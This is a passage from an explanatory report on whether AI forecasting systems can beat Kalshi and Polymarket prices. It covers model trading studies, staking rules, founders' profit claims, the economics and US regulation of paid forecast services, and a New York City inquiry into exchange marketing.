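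The much smaller losses on Polymarket are harder to explain. Models could search the whole exchange there, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 fixed series of markets. Choosing better markets may have helped, but Zhang and colleagues can't separate that effect from differences in pricing. The models may also have risked less, since one never traded and another made only 18 trades.

Four newer models then traded with simulated money for three days. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10%, but three days is too short to judge either model.

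### Newer models and a different staking rule

The best evidence that AI models can profit comes from a study of more recent ones. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, argue that a good forecaster needs a staking rule that still works when the forecasts are imperfect. Their main rule is to buy contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. For a yes-or-no market, if the bettor buys as many contracts as the gap (0.4 of a contract for a gap of 40 points), the profit before costs is:

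profit = ½ × (price's squared error − forecast's squared error + gap²)

The first two terms together measure how much the forecast improves on the price's Brier score, and the last term is never negative. So anyone who follows this rule on every question in a set, and has a better Brier score than the price over that set, must make a profit before costs.

The last term also explains how a less accurate forecaster can make money, as in Hubáček and Šír's examples. If the forecasts differ enough from the price, this term outweighs a worse Brier score.

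Gu and colleagues applied several staking rules to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket. The table gives results for the five leading entries they highlight. The letters mark different prompts for the same model.

| Model | Improvement on the price's Brier score | Return with stakes based on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% |
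| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −0.0056 | +7.3% |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are several versions newer than the models in *KellyBench*, were both significantly more accurate than the price and made significant profits. Betting the full Kelly stake would have lost everything with four of the five entries. With GPT-5.6 Sol it would have returned more than 1,200%, but the margin of error is too large to draw any conclusion from that figure.

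The returns are less impressive than they look because the simulation assumes a bettor could buy any amount without moving the price. The rule bets the most where the model disagrees most with the market, and those markets may have the fewest sellers. The highlighted entries are also the best of a larger group. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, which earns fees when people trade.

A small live trial addressed the first problem. Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. Gu and colleagues call its return very encouraging, but 26 days is a short record. They say they were testing whether the method still works with real fees and prices, not trying to prove a lasting advantage.

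Staking in proportion to the gap is dangerous when the forecasts are bad. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 58 bets based on an AI system's forecasts for Polymarket. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%. Staking $10 on each bet lost 10.7%, and staking in proportion to the gap lost 55.5%. The researchers' system, Raven-Agent, made 15.9% from the same forecasts. It skipped bets with stale prices, low confidence or too few sellers, and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount on the remaining 42. The researchers call the results preliminary because the sample is small. In live trading, the system had made $53.92 from 20 predictions.

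### Founders who report large profits

Some people who build AI forecasters say they have made far more. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of Preseen turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. It also reports that FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, said it was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blog's author believes both accounts.

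The Preseen figure alone can't rule out luck. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million ($35 divided by $2 million). If a million people each started with $35 and kept staking everything they had on fair bets, about 17 could reach $2 million, and we would hear mostly from those winners.

But if an AI system spreads its money over hundreds of bets a week, its account would almost never grow that much by luck. How the account grew would be much better evidence than the final balance, because a steady rise over thousands of bets would point to skill and a few huge wins would not. A full trading history, including any accounts that failed, would settle whether the growth came from skill or luck.

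Preseen's results elsewhere make the claim more plausible. Its bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and beat every human entrant in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, but was 40th partway through the summer cup. The evidence for FutureSearch's claim is weaker, because the blog omits how long the company had been ahead and how much money it had invested.

The Preseen founder may not be able to repeat his profit, even if it came entirely from skill. When asked whether he could do it again over the next seven months, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, a bettor can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects. The resulting gains are large compared with $35 but small for an investment fund, which also limits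 what the forecasts are worth to paying customers.

### What FutureSearch's portfolio could buy

FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) illustrates these limits with a simulated $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi from February 26, 2026. The company's AI forecast 153 markets, and the portfolio took positions in 24 where the forecast differed enough from the price. FutureSearch placed no real trades, but it counted only contracts that people were offering at acceptable prices at that moment. This is a stricter test than assuming any bet goes through at the listed price.

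Only about half the money could be bet because too few contracts were for sale. Eight of the 24 positions reached their target of $4,167. The AI and the market disagreed most about whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 times in February. The market price implied a 6% chance and the AI estimated 45%, but only $60 worth of contracts were available. At about 6 cents each, that is roughly 1,000 contracts, with an expected profit of about $390 if the AI's estimate was right.

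A gap that large is also a reason to doubt the forecast. Only two days of February were left, so the month's launch count was mostly settled. Either the few people trading had left an outdated price in place, or the AI had misread the count or the rules. When hardly anyone is trading, someone copying the AI's bets can't tell from the price which explanation is right.

The 24 positions are also less varied than they seem. FutureSearch says they cover many subjects, so the results don't depend on getting any one subject right. But four of them, worth about $15,700 or 31% of the money invested, depended largely on whether Jasmine Crockett or James Talarico would win the Democratic Senate primary in Texas. Two more, worth $7,300, were bets that Ali Khamenei would stay in power in Iran.

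FutureSearch hoped for a clear signal within a month or two, and said a return of 30% a year, or about 2.2% a month, would be remarkable. Even with 24 unrelated bets of equal size at even odds, the average return would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. This portfolio's results therefore cannot prove an edge of that size, and neither could those of a tipster with 24 picks and almost a third of the money on one contest.

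## Selling AI forecasts when a market price is free

Anyone can look up a price on Kalshi or Polymarket, so a company that charges for AI forecasts has to offer something the price doesn't. It might offer a better probability on a heavily traded question, a probability on a question where the market is weak, or an answer to a question that has no market. Customers who want better probabilities on heavily traded questions usually want to bet. The others more often have a decision to make, such as whether to reroute a ship, and a forecast can help them even if no bettor could profit from it.

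### Why sell a forecast instead of trading on it

People have long asked tipsters why they don't bet on their own picks. An AI company asked the same question can answer that it has too little money, the markets are too thin, bookmakers restrict winning accounts, or its customers don't want to bet.

In a large market, lack of money is a weak explanation for selling forecasts instead of trading on them, because a company that could prove a real edge would earn far more by finding investors than by selling subscriptions. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a study by Sheng and colleagues, which found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what their risk would explain) 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than other funds. At the low end, a $500 million fund would gain $10 million a year, while 1,000 subscribers paying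 $50 a month would bring in $600,000 a year.

In a thin market, a company needs little money to bet on its own forecasts, but it also has little to share with customers, because a few thousand dollars can use up the whole opportunity. Lack of money therefore best explains why a company sells picks when it has an edge but its record is too short to convince investors. Such a company should be willing to show customers that record.

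Regulation can also make selling forecasts easier than trading with other people's money. *Want To Get Into CFTC-Regulated Event Contract Markets?* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that anyone who pools other people's money to trade event contracts must normally register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. A company that sends identical picks to every subscriber usually doesn't have to.

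Forecasters whose bookmaker accounts are restricted have a good reason to sell picks on bookmakers' odds, but not to sell picks on exchange prices. Customers who follow good picks at bookmakers will eventually face the same restrictions.

The best reason to sell AI forecasts when a market price is free is that some customers need forecasts to make decisions. Suppose it costs a shipping company $200,000 to send a vessel around a conflict zone, and an attack would cost it $2 million. The detour saves money on average if the chance of an attack is above 10%. The market price implies 8%, so the company would sail through. If the true chance is 15%, a forecast that reveals this saves the company $100,000 on average (15% of $2 million, minus the cost of the detour). If the true chance is 9%, an accurate forecast saves nothing, because the company would sail through anyway.

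A shipping company can use a forecast without anyone taking the other side of a bet, and the forecast is still useful if a competitor buys it too. An essay in Asterisk (2026) names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of forecasts about the 2026 Iran war. Its author runs FutureSearch, the company behind the simulated Kalshi portfolio in the previous section, so they have an interest in this market.

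### How clients use up an edge

A bet on a mispriced contract removes part of the mispricing. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and traders on Kalshi are offering 1,000 contracts at each price from 50 to 59 cents. The first 1,000 contracts have an expected profit of 10 cents each, or 8.25 cents after the exchange's fee. The next 1,000 cost a cent more and earn about a cent less. At 59 cents, the fee is larger than the expected profit.

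Someone who bought every contract worth buying would get 9,000 for about $5,016, including fees, and expect to make $384. A service's clients could together expect to make at most that much from the pick, which averages $38 each for ten clients or $3.84 each for 100. If those 100 clients each paid $50 a month, the service would need about 13 such picks a month for them to earn back their subscriptions. The total could grow if new sellers offer contracts at the old prices, but other bettors who notice the mistake will reduce it.

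Rival AI systems also compete for the same profit. Galanis ran 1,772 small experimental markets with eight language models to test how AI traders affect one another. Each market had three AI traders and a yes-or-no question. Each trader had part of the information, and the parts together settled the answer. They traded with a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it after every trade.

Galanis found that models that scored higher on a general benchmark index made more money, but a model of given capability made less when its group was more capable on average. This edge depends on being ahead of the other traders, so a company that sells its forecaster to many of them loses it. Customers of the American trading platform Robinhood can now connect their own AI agents to their accounts, which will probably raise the level of competition further.

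Competition between AI traders does not correct every price. In Galanis's two easier types of puzzle, the typical market priced the right answer at almost $1. In the hardest type, which required traders to work out what others knew about what others knew, the typical price was 50 cents, the same as a coin toss. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the earlier models on everything except the hardest type, where their prices were near 50 cents instead of confidently wrong. Newer models may do better.

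Galanis reviews research on human traders that suggests where an edge over market prices might last. Page and Siemroth analyzed 664 experimental markets and found that prices absorbed almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. A service whose AI reads the same news as everyone else therefore seems less likely to beat the market than one with data that others lack. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later, so some pricing errors last a long time, probably in markets that few people watch.

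### Three products and their baselines

A claim to "beat the market" means something different for each kind of forecast, because the customer's free alternative is different.

| Product | What it should beat |
|---|---|
| Picks on liquid markets | The price at which customers can trade, after all fees |
| Forecasts where the market is thin | The market price, the historical frequency of similar events, and a general AI model with web search |
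| Forecasts on questions with no market | The historical frequency, the customer's own estimate, and a general AI model with web search |

The price on a liquid market is often one of several good free forecasts. In Asterisk's analysis, 85% of the money traded on markets that help people interpret economic and political news was on US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast. Galanis cites a 2026 study by Diercks and colleagues in which Kalshi's prices matched or beat professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth. An AI company that beats the professionals on these questions may still add no information beyond the market price.

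A heavily traded market can still have an inaccurate price. The essay's author sorted through about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets and kept 6,797 that could be useful to someone other than a bettor. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, trading volume and accuracy had no statistically significant relationship. The author suggests that popular short-term markets may attract poorly informed traders, or a few people who bet large amounts. A buyer should check how accurate the market prices in a seller's record were, as well as how heavily those markets were traded.

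It is easy to look skilled by beating prices in thin markets, where little money is bet. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it listed weekly questions about COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of only $8,000 each. One market gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021, shortly before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did exceed that number. Events with a 3% chance sometimes happen, but there were reportedly several other big misses. If a seller mixes thin markets with busy ones, an average score can hide that all of its advantage comes from the thin ones. Sellers should report results separately for each group.

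A forecast that beats the price in a thin market is worth little to bettors, who may find only $60 worth of contracts for sale, as FutureSearch did with its SpaceX forecast. It could be worth far more to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare. That demand is not guaranteed, though. According to the essay, no hospital system or disease agency appears to have used Kalshi's COVID markets.

Many questions that companies ask have no market. The essay argues that most people would prefer Claude's answer to a Polymarket price even if it were less accurate, because Claude can explain its reasoning, answer follow-up questions and discuss what to do next. This is plausible, but it also means that customers may keep paying for forecasts that are persuasive but wrong. Accuracy alone has been hard to sell. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but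 the author, who used to work there, says they have had minimal influence on institutions.

A customer can still test a service on questions without a market, as long as they have clear answers, such as "Will the regulator fine a company in our industry by June?" rather than "Will the new rules hurt our business?" The customer could put 100 questions that will resolve within a few months to both the service and an ordinary AI model with web search. The service should be more accurate than the model. It should also beat forecasts based on past frequency, such as 20% if 12 of the last 60 comparable investigations led to a fine.

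### How sellers get paid

Companies that build AI forecasters can earn money from customers' fees, from their own trades, or from exchanges that pay them for bringing in new users. FutureSearch sells AI forecasters and researchers, while Preseen's founder reports making a fortune by trading on Kalshi. A company can do all three, so a buyer should ask which apply.

Subscriptions to AI forecasts have the same economics as subscriptions to tipsters' picks, but a seller who also trades can profit from clients' purchases. In the example above, the seller could buy the first 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and then send out the pick. Once clients' purchases had pushed the price up, the seller could sell to later buyers at 58 cents and make about $45 after fees. This works even if the AI's forecasts are worthless, provided enough clients trust them. Subscribers have reason to ask whether the seller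 already holds a position and when it may sell.

Referral payments create a different incentive on exchanges than with bookmakers. An exchange collects its fee whether customers win or lose, so an affiliate with a share of the fees would earn more when customers trade more, not when they lose more. At Kalshi's standard rate, a customer pays $3.50 in fees to put $100 into 50-cent contracts and $6.30 to put it into 10-cent contracts. An AI service with such a deal would gain from sending frequent picks and favouring outsiders.

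Many affiliates who promote prediction markets work under an introducing broker's registration, according to *Advertising Prediction Markets?* (Pulliam, 2026), a note for the law firm Ifrah. An introducing broker earns money by soliciting or taking customers' orders without holding their funds. Affiliates who register, or work with a registered firm, take on stricter duties than a tipster with a bookmaker's referral link usually has.

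### A test for buyers

A buyer can check most of a seller's claims if the seller agrees to a few conditions before the trial starts.

The seller should send every forecast to an independent party before the outcome is known, along with the market price at that moment. AI companies can quickly produce thousands of forecasts on past events, but these may look more accurate than they should if the system had access to the outcomes. The seller should also record which version of the system made each forecast, because companies replace their models often and a good record from last year's version may be weak evidence of how well this year's will do.

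A company selling AI forecasts should publish all of them, including those from versions it has dropped. It can run 100 versions at little cost, whereas a human tipster has to do extra work to keep ten records. If none of the versions had any skill and each placed 200 unrelated bets at fair even odds, the best would typically show a return of about 18%. Versions of one AI system tend to agree, so their returns would be less spread out in practice. The company can avoid picking a lucky winner by naming in advance the version that counts.

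The seller should run each question twice, with and without the market price. If the forecasts are accurate only with the price, the customer is mostly paying for information they could get for free. The run without the price is also the best available evidence of how the system will do where no market exists. For that run, the seller has to filter prices out of the search results, because news articles increasingly quote Polymarket.

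A track record for picks should use prices that customers could have got. That means noting the prices on offer several minutes after each pick goes out, and the number of contracts available at each price. If a pick goes to 500 subscribers and 1,000 contracts are for sale, the record should count the profit on 1,000 contracts, however many the subscribers wanted.

Then the customer should deduct the fees and check how much weight the forecast deserves beside the price. Suppose an AI system says 60% when the midpoint between the buying and selling prices is 50 cents, an apparent edge of 10 points. Bridgewater's system got only about a third of the weight in the best blend with liquid-market prices. With that weight, the best estimate is 53.3%. If the gap between the buying and selling prices is 3 cents, the customer pays 51.5 cents plus a fee of 1.75 cents, or 53.25 cents in total. The expected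 profit is less than a tenth of a cent per contract, before paying for the subscription.

Measuring the weight takes a lot of forecasts. If prices are near 50 cents and the AI typically differs from them by 10 points, you need about 860 unrelated questions to statistically distinguish an estimated weight of one-third from zero. A tipster with ten picks a week would need more than a year and a half to make that many picks. An AI system could answer that many questions in a day, though finding 860 that don't depend on the same few events may take much longer.

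ForecastBench already meets some of these conditions, but it does not record what a customer could have bought. So a high rank there is better evidence for someone who needs a forecast to make a decision than for someone who wants to bet.

### American law on paid forecasts

In the US, the CFTC regards event contracts as swaps, a broad legal category of derivatives that includes agreements whose payout depends on an event with potential economic consequences. The law firm WilmerHale explains that under CFTC rules, anyone who makes a business of advising others on swaps for pay is a commodity trading advisor, even if the advice appears only in publications or electronic media. These advisors must register unless an exemption applies, and they may not take clients' money to trade with.

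The main registration exemption covers most ordinary pick services. The CFTC's *Exemption From Registration as a Commodity Trading Advisor* (2000) exempts advisers who provide standardized advice through media such as newsletters, websites and non-customized software. A CFTC letter explains that exempt advisers may not tailor recommendations to a client's circumstances or direct a client's account.

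An AI service that sends every subscriber the same probabilities would probably qualify for the exemption. A chatbot that asks what the customer already owns and suggests how much to stake probably would not, nor would an agent that trades on the customer's behalf. AI makes it easy to personalize advice, so companies may stop qualifying without noticing. The exemption is older than modern chatbots, and it is uncertain how the CFTC would apply it to them.

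CFTC advertising rules cover advisers whether or not they have to register. According to a 2001 CFTC letter, an adviser who presents simulated results must prominently display a prescribed warning about the limits of those results. This requirement matters for new AI forecasters, which usually have little to show except tests on past events and portfolios without real money. The CFTC's *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007) restricted the use of testimonials and extended the rules to electronic media.

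In August 2026, after receiving reports of misleading promotions, the CFTC reminded exchanges that the law against fraud applies to the marketing of event contracts. The notice created no new rule, but Pulliam says its reasoning also covers affiliates, and advises them not to call contracts risk-free, exaggerate likely profits or make claims they can't support. The CFTC also told regulated firms not to show prices as American bookmaker odds, according to *CFTC Tells Prediction Markets* (Chepkova, 2026). Those odds show a 40-cent contract as +150, meaning that a winning $100 stake earns a $150 profit.

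Under general consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that make earnings claims without evidence. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases that included several against businesses promising easy income from AI-powered online stores. A company that says its AI will make subscribers rich on Kalshi would also need evidence for that claim.

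Courts could still decide that the CFTC does not regulate sports contracts. *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes a federal district court ruling that sports contracts are not swaps. The CFTC supported an appeal of that ruling. In a separate case, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. If the view that sports contracts are not swaps prevails, the rules for trading advisers would probably not cover paid picks on them, just as they generally don't cover picks on ordinary bookmakers' odds, and state law would matter more.

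### The New York City inquiry

In August 2026, the New York City Council began investigating how Kalshi, Polymarket, Coinbase and Gemini Titan advertise to city residents, especially young people. The investigation covers allegations that Polymarket used or allowed influencers who did not disclose their role, showed trades that never took place, or presented losing bets as winners. The Council noted that key marketing restrictions on casinos and online sportsbooks do not currently apply to prediction markets.

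*Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes the preliminary findings the Council published on November 24. Polymarket's representatives acknowledged problems with a programme that ran from January to June 2026 and used social media advertisements showing fictitious profits on a mock trading website. Buyers of AI picks are likely to see similar tricks, since faking a screenshot of a winning account is even easier than deleting losing picks from a record.

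The findings also show that individual Kalshi users in New York City lost $52.5 million between January 1 and November 1, 2026, an average of about $108 for each of the 484,000 accounts. Users aged 18 to 20 lost about $175 per account. Institutions made large gains, about $340 million according to a social media post that Gouker reproduces. Some of that probably came from quoting both buying and selling prices and earning the difference, rather than from better forecasts. Subscribers to an AI pick service would still often be trading against professionals who pay for better data and faster systems.

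The Council has scheduled a hearing for December 14 on the findings and on proposed marketing rules for prediction market companies. Its inquiry is about the exchanges, so a company that sells AI forecasts would be affected mainly if it also earned money by referring customers to them.
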